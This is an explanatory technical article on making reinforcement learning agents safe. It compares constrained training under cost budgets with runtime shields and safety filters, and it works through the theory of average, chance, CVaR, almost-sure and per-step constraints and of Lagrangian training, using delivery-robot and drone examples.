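# Training-time guarantees and runtime safeguards for reinforcement learning agents: why risk remains after constrained training

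## Two ways to make a reinforcement learning agent safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions in an environment and receiving a numerical score for the results. Researchers have applied it to board games, driving, manufacturing, finance and healthcare. An agent can cause harm both during and after training. Engineers can train it to choose harmful actions only rarely, or they can add a separate mechanism that blocks harmful actions when the agent attempts them. A common recommendation is to do both.

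Suppose a small wheeled robot carries parcels along city pavements and must not hit people. Its *state* at any moment consists of its position, speed and battery charge, and the positions of the people around it. The robot picks an *action*, such as braking or turning left, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, say 10 points for handing over the parcel and a small deduction for every second on the way. The robot's *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. One complete run, from the depot to the customer's door, is an *episode*. Over many thousands of episodes, often in simulation, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

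That reward doesn't account for people. A robot that brushes past pedestrians at full speed saves seconds and scores better. Designers can deduct points for each collision, but they have to set the deduction in advance, without knowing how many collisions will remain. The robot will still collide occasionally to save time if the deduction is too small, and may learn to stay in the depot if it is too large. In one simulation from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, a drone had to deliver a package past buildings, with a 5% chance that the wind would push it off course. Although the drone lost reward for crashing, it still settled on the shortest and narrowest route, where the risk of hitting a building was relatively high.

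A *cost* is a number, separate from the reward, that the agent incurs when it does something unsafe. For example, the robot might incur a cost of 1 for each collision with a person. The sum over one run is the episode cost, and the designer sets a limit on its average, called the *cost budget* and written d. With d = 0.001, the robot may cause on average one collision per thousand deliveries. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement, the constrained Markov decision process, as the prevalent formal framework for safe reinforcement learning in recent years.

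### Changing the policy, and changing what can happen

*Constrained training* looks for the policy that earns the most reward among those that keep the average episode cost within d. Many algorithms do this by penalizing cost, raising the penalty while the policy's average cost is above d and lowering it when the average is below d. Instead of setting the penalty by hand, the designer sets the tolerable frequency of collisions, and the algorithm searches for the penalty that produces it.

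Constrained training produces a different policy, under which the robot keeps farther from people and slows down near a school gate. But the budget remains in the training software. The network that drives the robot ordinarily has no meter that counts collisions and no rule that forbids them, so the constraint is reflected only in the actions the network tends to produce. If the robot meets a scene unlike anything in its training, the network still produces an action, and the motors carry it out.

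A *runtime safeguard* is any mechanism outside the policy that watches the agent in operation and can block, replace or stop its actions. It leaves the network alone. The policy may still call for full speed ahead, but the wheels do not receive the command. Four terms recur:

- A *monitor* is the part that detects danger, for example a person about to step into the robot's path. Alone, it raises an alarm and changes nothing.
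- A *shield* replaces or forbids an unsafe action before it takes effect. Designers usually compute it from a finite model, such as a map that divides the pavement into cells.
- A *safety filter* does the same job on the original continuous system, where positions and speeds can take any value.
- A *backup controller* is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the safeguard classes the agent's action as unsafe. For the robot it might do no more than brake to a standstill.

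Engineers can also place a shield around an agent that is still learning, so the word "runtime" can be slightly misleading. A half-trained robot has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and the shield blocks the worst of them before they reach the motors.

The two methods suit different kinds of requirement. A cost budget limits an average, whereas a rule such as "never come closer than half a metre to a person" has to hold at every step of every run. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such hard limits are difficult for learning algorithms, and that engineers therefore often enforce them with external mechanisms such as safety filters.

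### The two-layer argument

The case for using both methods together has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Constrained training lowers the frequency of violations.
2. It does not lower that frequency to a known zero.
3. A separate check during operation can catch some of the violations that remain.
4. So an agent whose violations do serious harm needs both.

For the robot, a violation is a collision with a person. The second premise holds for two reasons. First, the budget is usually above zero. A fleet that makes 10,000 deliveries a day with d = 0.001 can hit ten people a day and remain within its limit. Second, the premise concerns what is "known", and even if the robot's policy would never hit anyone, its owner has no proof of that. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ordinary reinforcement learning gives no safety guarantee in training or in deployment, even when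 the agent has stopped exploring and takes the action it has learned to be best. A cost budget gives training a safety target but does not prove that the resulting policy is safe.

The third premise has to be modest because a safeguard acts on a model of the world and on sensor readings, and either can be wrong. A safeguard's *miss rate* is the share of violations reaching it that it fails to stop. The safeguard must also be actually separate from the policy. If both rely on the same camera, neither can detect a pedestrian whom the camera does not pick up.

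The premises show only that a safeguard can remove some of the violations that remain after training. The conclusion that the robot *needs* both layers also requires an unstated premise, that either layer alone leaves too much risk. Critics can dispute this premise by arguing that training alone or the safeguard alone is enough.

### A good enough filter, or a good enough policy

A very good filter would seem to make constrained training unnecessary, because it would block any unsafe action the policy proposed before the robot carried it out. Research on shields supports this view. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield built for the worst case, which guarantees that the agent never breaks the safety rule during or after training. Since the shield enforces the rule, the agent does not necessarily have to learn it, and designers can use a simpler reward. In one simulation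 in the article, a drone delivers packages while the designers assume that a second drone is trying to ram it. The shielded drone had no collisions over five training runs. It also learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded drone took, because the shield handled the hard part, which was avoiding the other drone. By the same reasoning, one could train the delivery robot for speed alone and rely on the filter to protect pedestrians.

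That simulation used a small grid, though, and the designers had a model of it from which to compute the shield. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. A shield that keeps the robot out of every state marked "collision" still relies on the vision system to recognise a crouching child as a person, and it gives no protection in a dangerous state that the model wrongly marks as harmless. Planning for the worst case may also leave the robot with no safe action. If the model assumes that any pedestrian may lunge in any direction at any time, even standing still on a crowded pavement may count as unsafe. Designers then settle for a shield that allows actions whose risk stays below some threshold. With such a shield, the policy matters again, because a robot that takes the permitted risk at every step will accumulate far more risk than one that seldom comes near the threshold.

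The opposite objection is that a very good policy doesn't need a shield. A well-designed shield does not interfere with safe actions, so it makes no difference to an agent that never attempts an unsafe one. In the ramming simulation, the unshielded drone also eventually learned to avoid collisions, and it reached a similar reward. Building the model behind a shield also takes work, the computation can be heavy, and an over-cautious shield will stop the robot unnecessarily.

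Removing the filter is reasonable only if someone has established that the policy's violation rate without it is low enough, and rare violations are hard to rule out by testing. A robot that hits a person once in 10,000 deliveries has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test deliveries without a collision. A fleet of these robots making 10,000 deliveries a day would hit someone about once a day. So a trial in which the filter never intervenes is only weak evidence that the filter is unnecessary.

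### The older engineering form of the argument

Machine designers faced this choice long before anyone trained a reinforcement learning policy. ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out their general method. The designer determines how people will use and foreseeably misuse the machine, identifies the hazards, estimates the risk from each, and reduces it where necessary, using three kinds of measures in a fixed order. The first is *inherently safe design*, which removes a hazard or lowers its risk by changing the machine itself, without guards or protective devices. The second is *safeguarding*, for hazards that the designer cannot reasonably eliminate and risks that design cannot sufficiently reduce. The third is *information for use*, which includes warnings, signs and instructions. For example, a conventional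 delivery robot would get a motor too weak to exceed walking pace, then a scanner that stops the wheels when someone comes close, then a warning label and a handbook.

An earlier edition, ISO (2003), explains that the order exists because features inherent in a machine are likely to remain effective, whereas experience has shown that "even well-designed safeguarding ...", that people may defeat it, and that they may not follow instructions. The 2010 edition combined the earlier texts without technical change.

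In the two-layer argument, constrained training corresponds to safe design, and the runtime safeguard corresponds to the guard. But a weak motor is weak on every pavement, while a policy that rarely hits people in training has shown that property only under its training conditions and may lose it elsewhere. ISO's reason for trusting design more than guards therefore does not apply to a trained network, and with such a network the simple guard may well deserve more trust. The machine-safety tradition supports having both layers but does not settle which one to rely on more.

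The same ISO standard defines *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and *residual risk* as the "risk remaining after protective measures" are in place. It distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's measures from the residual risk after all measures, including those of the user, such as training and supervision. One must therefore say which measures a residual risk figure takes into account. Suppose the robot's trained policy alone would hit a person once in 10,000 deliveries, and a safeguard misses one in twenty of those collisions. The rate falls to one in 200,000, but this covers only the probability of harm, not its severity. If the safeguard brakes too late to prevent a collision but reduces a hard blow to a nudge, the number of violations stays the same while the risk falls.

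ISO is revising the standard and plans to publish the second edition in April 2027. The draft, *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the definition of residual risk almost word for word and extends the scope to the main implications of machine learning for machine safety, including AI whose behaviour changes by itself.

European law has adopted much the same order. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires a risk management system for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under paragraph 5, as given on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must then add mitigation and control measures for risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give the organisations that use the system the information they need. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall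 residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article gives no figure for acceptable risk, but paragraph 8 requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed beforehand, and a cost budget could plausibly serve as one of these.

As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 9 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The amendment also moved machinery into a section of Annex I to which Article 9 does not apply directly. If the delivery robot legally counts as machinery, its manufacturer will instead meet the corresponding duties in the EU's Machinery Regulation, to which the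 European Commission must add matching requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

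## Theory: what a limit on average cost says about one episode

Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost is 10, although no single episode has a cost close to that. With a cost budget of 25, the policy is well inside its limit, and constrained training would add no penalty to make it safer. Yet the cost of each bad episode is four times the budget.

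The formal framework behind such a limit is the constrained Markov decision process, which researchers usually trace to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an ordinary decision process with a safety constraint added. The ordinary part consists of the states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward, the length of an episode and a probability distribution over starting states. The safety part consists of a cost for each state and action, and a threshold. Write R for the total reward of an episode and C for its total cost. The problem is then to

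maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over all episodes the policy could produce, and d is the cost budget.

That average is taken over all starting points as well as chance events during the episode. Suppose the delivery robot is limited to an average of 0.001 collisions per delivery, and one delivery in a hundred passes a school. If the robot hits a child on one in ten of those deliveries and never hits anyone elsewhere, its average is exactly 0.001, so it meets the limit despite posing an intolerable risk outside the school.

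Limiting the average is popular partly because it is convenient. Wachi and colleagues point out that total cost then has the same mathematical structure as total reward, so algorithms that penalise cost can reuse existing reward methods. Training may fail to meet the limit, and even a policy whose true average cost is at most d can behave very differently from one episode to the next.

### What the average does restrict

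Suppose a fraction p of episodes cost at least k times the budget. Those episodes alone contribute at least p × k × d to the average, and the other episodes can't pull it back down, because no episode has a negative cost. Since the average is at most d, p can be at most 1/k. This is Markov's inequality:

P(C ≥ kd) ≤ 1/k.

With a budget of 25, at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more, and at most one in a hundred can cost 2,500 or more. A tenth of the opening policy's episodes cost 100, which is less than half the share the inequality allows.

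Tightening this bound requires knowing more about the policy, because a policy whose cost is exactly kd in a fraction 1/k of episodes and zero in the rest has an average cost of exactly d. The bound is also useless at k = 1, where a designer would most like to have one. With a budget of 25, for example, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still exceed the budget in 96% of episodes if its cost is 26 in those episodes and zero in the rest, since its average cost is then 24.96.

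If a violation means any unsafe event, rather than an episode over budget, the share of episodes with a violation can reach 100%. An agent that causes 25 unsafe events in every episode, at a cost of 1 each, has an average cost of 25 and still meets a limit of 25. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) make this point in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that average limits often do not suit safety-critical uses such as driving, where even one collision with a pedestrian is unacceptable.

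### A task in which the best policy spends the whole budget

The policies above are invented examples of what the constraint permits. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes a small task in which optimisation itself leads to a wide spread of costs. The agent starts in a single state and has two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage, and leaves the agent in the same state. Going right ends the episode.

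Suppose the average damage must be at most c. The state here is the same at every decision, so a policy that depends only on the current state goes left with a fixed probability p. The number of left moves before the first right move then averages p/(1 − p). More left moves mean more reward, so the best such policy uses the largest p that the limit allows. This is p = c/(1 + c), where the average damage equals c.

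With c = 5, the agent goes left with probability 5/6. This policy is optimal and satisfies its constraint exactly, but damage exceeds the budget of 5 whenever the first six moves all go left, which happens with probability (5/6)⁶, or about 33%. Damage reaches 20 in about 2.6% of episodes, far below the 25% that Markov's inequality allows. In one episode out of six, the agent goes right immediately and earns nothing, and damage is exactly 5 in only about 7% of episodes.

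Castellano and colleagues compare this policy with one that goes left exactly five times and then right, which always does 5 units of damage. Both policies earn 5 and do 5 units of damage on average, so they are equally good under the constrained decision process. The problem as posed allows either one, so a designer could end up with the erratic policy, whose damage varies more, without earning any more reward.

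Training tends to produce the erratic policy because algorithms usually consider only policies based on the current state, since these can do as well as policies with a memory when the constraint is an average. But an agent has to count its left moves to stop after five. Without a count, an agent that has any chance of going left also has some chance of going left six times in a row.

### A small risk taken many times

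Now suppose the only cost is 1, incurred when a catastrophe such as a fatal collision ends the episode. Each episode then has a cost of 0 or 1, so the average cost is the probability of a catastrophe. This is the most favourable case for a limit on average cost, because the limit d caps that probability.

The cap applies to one episode, but a deployed agent runs many. If each episode independently has a 0.001 probability of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 episodes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over 3,000 episodes, it is about 95%.

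A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe in 1,000 episodes can divide 0.01 by 1,000 and set d at 0.00001. This works even if the episodes aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. The 63% figure, however, assumes independence. Robots that run the same network on the same icy morning may well fail together. Catastrophes would then happen on fewer days but several at a time, and the expected number per thousand episodes would still be one.

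*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) uses the example of aircraft landings to suggest that a 0.99 probability of success may not be high enough. The acceptable budget depends on how often people will run the agent, and a training algorithm that processes one episode at a time does not account for that.

### Harm that comes late

Most definitions of the constraint do not add up costs at face value. They multiply the cost at each step by a power of a *discount factor* γ, a number slightly below 1:

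C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no fixed end, and much of reinforcement learning theory relies on it. It expresses a mild preference for earlier reward, but when applied to harm, it makes a late collision count less than an early one.

With γ = 0.99, a cost's weight halves about every 69 steps. At step 500 its weight is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. Suppose the delivery robot makes one decision per second and has a discounted budget of 0.001. A policy under which it hits someone after 500 seconds in 15% of deliveries would still satisfy the constraint. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the weight at step 500 to about 0.6.

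The length of time the discount covers depends on how often the agent acts. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot whose policy makes 50 decisions a second, so 500 steps take ten seconds. With γ = 0.99, a fall at the end of those ten seconds would have almost no weight. For tasks that end, a designer can avoid this problem by not discounting the cost.

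### Limiting the probability of a violation

Several stricter constraints replace the average with something closer to what a person in a particular episode cares about. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that anything unsafe happens at all:

P(the episode contains an unsafe state) ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.01, each episode has at least a 99% chance of containing no unsafe moment. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives a version for accumulated cost, P(C > η) ≤ ε, which limits how often the total exceeds a threshold η. With η = 25 and ε = 0.05, this would rule out the opening policy, whose cost exceeds 25 in 10% of episodes.

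A chance constraint limits how often damage exceeds a threshold, but not by how much. If the left-right task allows damage above 5 in at most 10% of episodes, a policy with a memory could go left five times in each of nine episodes out of ten and ten thousand times in the tenth. It would satisfy the chance constraint and collect an enormous reward. An ordinary limit on average damage is safer here because it forbids this policy.

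Testers also have to estimate the probability from a finite number of trials. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) therefore specifies both the required probability of a violation-free episode and the required confidence that the policy achieves it. The method counts each test episode as a pass or a fail and updates a probability distribution over the true pass rate, initially treating all rates as equally likely. Under its formula, 95% confidence in a pass rate of at least 99.9% requires 2,994 test episodes with no violations. If one episode fails, the total rises to about 4,700.

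Requiring a high probability of staying safe throughout an episode also makes training harder. Policy-gradient algorithms improve a policy by estimating how a small change in it would change the quantity of interest. The formula for this estimate is standard for a sum of costs, but Chen and colleagues report that none was readily available for the probability of staying safe throughout, which they think may explain why researchers normally use cumulative limits. They provide one in this paper and in earlier work, but training can still be difficult in practice. When Mestres and colleagues trained robots directly on whether each episode was safe or unsafe, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was so sparse, and they went back to a cumulative cost.

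A limit on average cumulative cost can serve as a chance constraint if the designer assigns an undiscounted cost of 1 to every step in an unsafe state and limits the average total per episode to δ. Every episode with a violation contains at least one unsafe step, so the share of such episodes cannot exceed the average number of unsafe steps per episode. This is Markov's inequality again, with a limit below 1. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) proposed a cumulative substitute that preserves the safety guarantee for episodic tasks. For δ = 0.01 and episodes of 500 steps, it allows an average of at most one unsafe step in 50,000.

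Mestres and colleagues calculate how much discounting weakens the implication. If the designer keeps the same allowance per step but discounts both the costs and the allowance, the guaranteed limit on the probability that an episode contains a violation rises from δ to δκ, where κ is the average of 1/γᵏ over the steps k of the episode. For 500 steps and γ = 0.999, κ is about 1.3, so a limit of 1% becomes 1.3%. For γ = 0.99, κ is about 30 and the limit becomes 30%, though the actual share of episodes with a violation may be much lower. The designer can restore the original guarantee by dividing the allowance by κ, which makes the constraint stricter.

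A policy that meets the cumulative constraint also meets the chance constraint, but the reverse doesn't always hold. Suppose an agent gets stuck in an unsafe region for 100 steps in one episode out of a hundred and is otherwise safe. Its probability of a violation is 1%, which satisfies the chance constraint. Its average number of unsafe steps per episode is 1, a hundred times the cumulative limit of 0.01. Using the cumulative constraint as a substitute would therefore rule out this policy, which may sacrifice a good deal of reward.

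Chen and colleagues bound that loss. If the policy class is rich enough to represent any policy, then the best reward under the chance constraint exceeds the best reward under the undiscounted substitute by at most

λ × δ × T/(T + 1),

where the steps run from 0 to T and λ measures how much reward the agent would gain from a slightly looser limit on the fraction of unsafe steps. If λ is 200 and δ is 0.05, the substitute loses at most about 10 points of reward. The loss is therefore small where safety is easy to achieve, and it can be large where every bit of safety costs a lot of reward. Making δ smaller does not guarantee a proportional improvement, because λ itself depends on δ.

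### Limiting the average of the worst episodes

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes severity into account. At the 10% level, it is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, and the constraint requires this average to stay within the budget. The opening policy has an overall average of 10 but a CVaR of 100, so a budget of 25 rules it out. The left-right policy with an average damage of 5 has a CVaR of about 17.6.

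Sootla and colleagues credit Yinlam Chow and others with proposing a limit on CVaR in place of the average, and they give a standard formula for it. At the 10% level it reads

CVaR(C) = minimum over ν of ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / 0.1.

Here ν is a trial cut-off. The formula takes the amount by which each episode's cost exceeds the cut-off, averages it over all episodes, divides by the fraction of episodes in the tail and adds the cut-off back. The value of ν that minimises the result is the cost at which the worst tenth begins. For the opening policy, any ν from 0 to 100 gives a result of 100. Training has to search for ν and the policy together.

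A CVaR limit gives a stronger guarantee for one episode than a limit on the plain average, but it still constrains a group of episodes. Almost one episode in ten can exceed the budget. With a budget of 25, a policy that has a cost of 26 in 9.6% of episodes and zero in the rest has a CVaR of 24.96. The maximum frequency of large overruns is ten times lower than under the plain average, because the worst tenth of episodes must itself average no more than the budget. At most 0.1/k of episodes can have a cost of k times the budget, for k of 1 or more, so one episode in a hundred can still have a cost of 250.

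The CVaR at this level must also be estimated from less data, because only the worst tenth of episodes count. An algorithm that runs 1,000 episodes can use all of them to estimate an average, but only 100 to estimate this CVaR, and only 10 at the 1% level.

### Limiting every episode

An *almost-sure constraint* applies the budget to each episode instead of to a group:

P(C ≤ d) = 1.

A constraint that holds "almost surely" holds with probability one, so in the left-right task with a budget of 5, an episode with damage of 6 must have probability zero. Castellano and colleagues prove that policies that depend only on the current state are no longer sufficient for such constraints. In the left-right task, the only policy of this kind that never exceeds the budget always goes right and earns no reward.

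They solve this by adding the remaining budget to the state. The agent starts with a balance of 5, and each unit of damage reduces it by one. This gives the policy a running count of damage, which the delivery robot's network lacked. The policy can now act differently in the starting state with 3 units left than in the starting state with none left. They prove that a policy that sees only the state and the balance can earn as much reward as one that remembers the entire episode.

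The same idea gives a test for each action. For every state and action, Castellano and colleagues define the smallest balance with which the agent can take that action and be certain of finishing within budget. For each possible next state, they take the smallest balance that suffices from there and add one unit if damage is possible on the way. The largest of these sums is the minimum balance for the action, and the agent may take the action only if it has at least that much left.

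The calculation depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities, so it can require less data than learning the best policy. However, the agent must have encountered every possible transition. If each possible transition has a probability of at least μ, the number of samples needed per state-action pair grows in proportion to 1/μ. For a system with 100 states and 5 actions, and 99% confidence that no possible transition is missing, the bound gives about 16,000 samples per pair when μ is 0.001, and about 16 million when μ is one in a million. The "probability one" guarantee therefore applies to the model, and the calculated minimum can be too low if a damaging transition is so rare that it never appeared in the data.

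Sootla and colleagues used the same principle in Sauté (short for "safety augmented"), a method for larger systems with continuous states. The remaining budget z starts at d, and after a cost of l it becomes (z − l)/γ, where dividing by γ accounts for discounting. While z is at least zero, the agent receives the usual penalty for doing its task slowly or badly. Once z falls below zero, the penalty becomes infinite, so no policy that risks exceeding the budget can be optimal. Because the method changes the environment and not the learning algorithm, engineers can use it with almost any existing algorithm. They can also train one policy for a range of budgets by varying the initial value of z.

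An algorithm can't work with an infinite penalty, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite one. They prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows, but any finite penalty gives only an approximation. Suppose the total penalty for exceeding the budget is 1,000 points, and a shortcut saves 5 points but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding it. The expected penalty is 1 point, so the policy still does better on average by taking the shortcut. Someone again has to set the penalty, though the policy can now observe its remaining budget and become more careful as it runs out.

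Discounting is a problem here too. With a budget of 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent that has incurred no cost for 500 steps can then incur more than 150 units and still stay within its discounted budget with certainty.

A limit that must hold with probability one may also be impossible to meet. If every available action has some chance of causing damage and the episode can go on indefinitely, no finite damage budget is certain to be enough. A drone in gusty wind plausibly faces this problem, since certainty is possible only under a model that limits how strong the gusts can be.

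### Limiting every step

A *per-step constraint* applies at each moment:

P(cₜ ≤ ξ) = 1 at every step t,

where cₜ is the cost at that step and ξ is the threshold. The rule that a robot must never come closer than half a metre to a person has this form. If ξ is zero and every unsafe event has a positive cost, an episode that satisfies the constraint contains no unsafe events. If ξ is above zero, small costs can still build up, and 500 steps at 0.1 each add up to 50.

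A per-step limit isn't always this strict. Wachi and colleagues also list a version that limits only the average cost at each step over all episodes, which has the weaknesses of any average. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez include one that limits the probability of a violation at each step. With a probability of 0.001 per step and independent steps, about 39% of 500-step episodes would contain a violation.

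A strict per-step rule requires foresight. A robot moving at full speed one metre from a pedestrian still obeys the half-metre rule, but it may already be unable to stop in time. To keep the rule at every step, the agent has to avoid all states from which a later violation is inevitable, and finding those states requires a model or extensive experience. Wachi and colleagues relate such constraints to control barrier functions, a tool from control theory that engineers also use to build safety filters. They also note that algorithms for per-step limits typically aim for safety during training, whereas algorithms for cumulative limits usually aim for it only once training has converged.

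Wachi and colleagues show that an almost-sure budget for a whole episode is equivalent to a per-step limit whose threshold at each step is the remaining budget. If 3 units remain, the next step may cost at most 3. Per-step limits with changing thresholds therefore include both fixed per-step limits and almost-sure episode budgets as special cases.

### How the limits compare, and what they cost in reward

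Some of these constraints imply others. If no episode exceeds the budget, neither the average over all episodes nor the average over the worst tenth can exceed it. A CVaR limit at the 10% level also implies that at most 10% of episodes exceed the budget. The chance constraint is harder to rank because it restricts the frequency of overruns more than a limit on the average does, but permits overruns of any size.

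Wachi and colleagues observe that constraints that must hold with probability one usually give more safety and less reward than constraints on averages, and that the choice depends on how much safety the application requires. The left-right task lets us quantify this tradeoff. For each limit, the table gives the best policy that depends only on the current state, with a damage budget of 5. In the last row, the policy can also depend on the remaining budget.

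| Limit | Chance of going left | Average reward | Episodes with damage above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage at most 5 | 83% | 5.0 | 33% |
| At most 10% of episodes above 5 | 68% | 2.1 | 10% |
| Worst 10% of episodes average at most 5 | 55% | 1.2 | 2.7% |
| Never above 5 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Never above 5, remaining budget visible | 100% until the budget is gone | 5.0 | 0% |

Without memory, a policy loses reward with each gain in safety, and it earns none if it must be certain to stay within the limit. If the policy can also observe how much of its cost budget remains, it can stay within the limit with certainty and still earn the full reward of 5. In this task, then, a strict limit reduces reward only when the policy cannot observe how much cost it has already incurred.

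This task is an easy case, however, because damage comes one unit at a time and only when the agent chooses it, so the agent can use up its budget exactly. If each left move instead had a 1% chance of doing 10 units of damage and otherwise did none, the average damage per move would fall to 0.1, and a policy with an average limit of 5 could go left 50 times per episode on average. Under the almost-sure limit, the agent could not go left even once, with or without a counter, because a single move could exceed the budget.

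## Theory: why a trained policy can miss even its average limit

The policy that solves a constrained problem meets its cost budget by definition, but a training algorithm stops after a finite amount of computation and may return a different policy. This hardly matters for a small problem with known transition probabilities. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that one can find the optimum by solving a linear program, in which the unknowns are how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. A delivery robot with a camera has far too many states for this, and nobody knows its transition probabilities. Its designers have to use methods that approach a solution step by step, and those methods have weaker guarantees.

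### The Lagrangian method

Most modern algorithms for constrained training are *primal-dual*, according to Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. They put a price λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, on each unit of cost and combine reward and cost in a single score:

L = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d).

Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the policy to raise the score at the current price, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with λ times the cost subtracted from the reward. The second changes the price:

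λ ← max(0, λ + α(E[C] − d)),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. An overrun raises the price and an underspend lowers it, though never below zero.

Suppose the delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever it passes within half a metre of someone, and its budget is an average of 1 per delivery. A fast route through a market earns 10 points and has an average cost of 2. A slow route around the market earns 6 points and has no cost. At price λ the fast route is worth 10 − 2λ, so it scores better as long as λ is below 2. With α = 0.8, and a policy update that always finds the best route at the current price, training goes like this:

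| Update | Price λ | Route | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | 2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | fast | 2 |
| 3 | 1.6 | fast | 2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | slow | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | fast | 2 |
| 6 | 2.4 | slow | 0 |

From the third update on, the Lagrange multiplier alternates between 1.6 and 2.4, and the policy alternates between the two routes. The best policy within the cost limit takes each route half the time, for an average reward of 8 and an average cost of 1, but training never produces it. A smaller α makes the multiplier swing less, but at any value other than 2, the highest-scoring policy still takes one route every time. At exactly 2, all mixtures of the two routes score the same, so even the correct multiplier does not determine the right policy.

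Zhou, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, describe this mismatch in general terms. When the penalty weight on the constraint is fixed, these methods tend to produce policies that never randomise, while the best policy under a constraint usually has to. With one constraint, though, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state at one step of the episode.

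A neural network changes gradually and won't switch between routes as abruptly as this, but the multiplier that penalises cost can still lag behind the policy. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports an example in which a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe strip. Under primal-dual training, the robot stayed roughly within its cost limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then spiked because the multiplier could not rise fast enough to offset the extra reward from running.

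### Errors that cancel

Once the policies in the two-route example start to alternate, every second policy has an average cost of 2d, which breaks the limit, and the rest have a cost of zero. The average across these policies is still exactly d.

Many convergence theorems guarantee only an average of this kind. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees apply to a *mixture policy*. To use one, the designer stores every policy from training and picks one at random to deploy. The average over all possible draws meets the limit, but the policy drawn may violate it badly. Engineers normally deploy the last policy instead. In the example, the robot will incur twice its permitted cost for as long as it operates if training stops after update 5, but no cost if training stops after update 6.

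Two running totals distinguish these cases. Let Jₖ be the average cost of the policy in use during episode k. Over K episodes,

weak regret = sum of (Jₖ − d),

strong regret = sum of max(0, Jₖ − d).

After 1,000 episodes that alternate between average costs of 0 and 2d, the weak regret is zero and the strong regret is 500d. Under a useful guarantee, the strong regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. A bound on the strong regret also limits the number of bad episodes. If the strong regret is 50, at most 500 episodes can have used a policy whose average cost was 0.1 or more over budget. Researchers define matching totals for lost reward.

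Strong regret prevents a safe policy from offsetting an unsafe one, but it still measures each policy by its average, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones under the same policy.

### What researchers have proved about the last policy

In 2020 Yonathan Efroni and others gave an algorithm whose strong regret grows in proportion to √K. It solves linear programs as it learns, which is slow for large problems, and they left open whether a primal-dual method could avoid cancellation too. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) achieves the same growth rate with a related method, but that method needs a starting policy that the designer already knows to be safe by a margin. The 2024 paper by Müller, Alatur and colleagues gave the first efficient primal-dual method with a guarantee on strong regret.

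The method adds two terms to the score. One rewards randomness in the policy (its *entropy*), and the other pulls the multiplier λ towards zero. The first term alone stops the oscillation in the two-route example. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the share of deliveries on the fast route becomes 1/(1 + e^(2λ−4)), which falls smoothly as λ rises and equals one half at λ = 2. With α still at 0.8, λ reaches 1.99 after five updates and settles there. In most problems, though, the extra terms also push the policy away from the true optimum. Making them smaller reduces this error but damps the oscillation more slowly.

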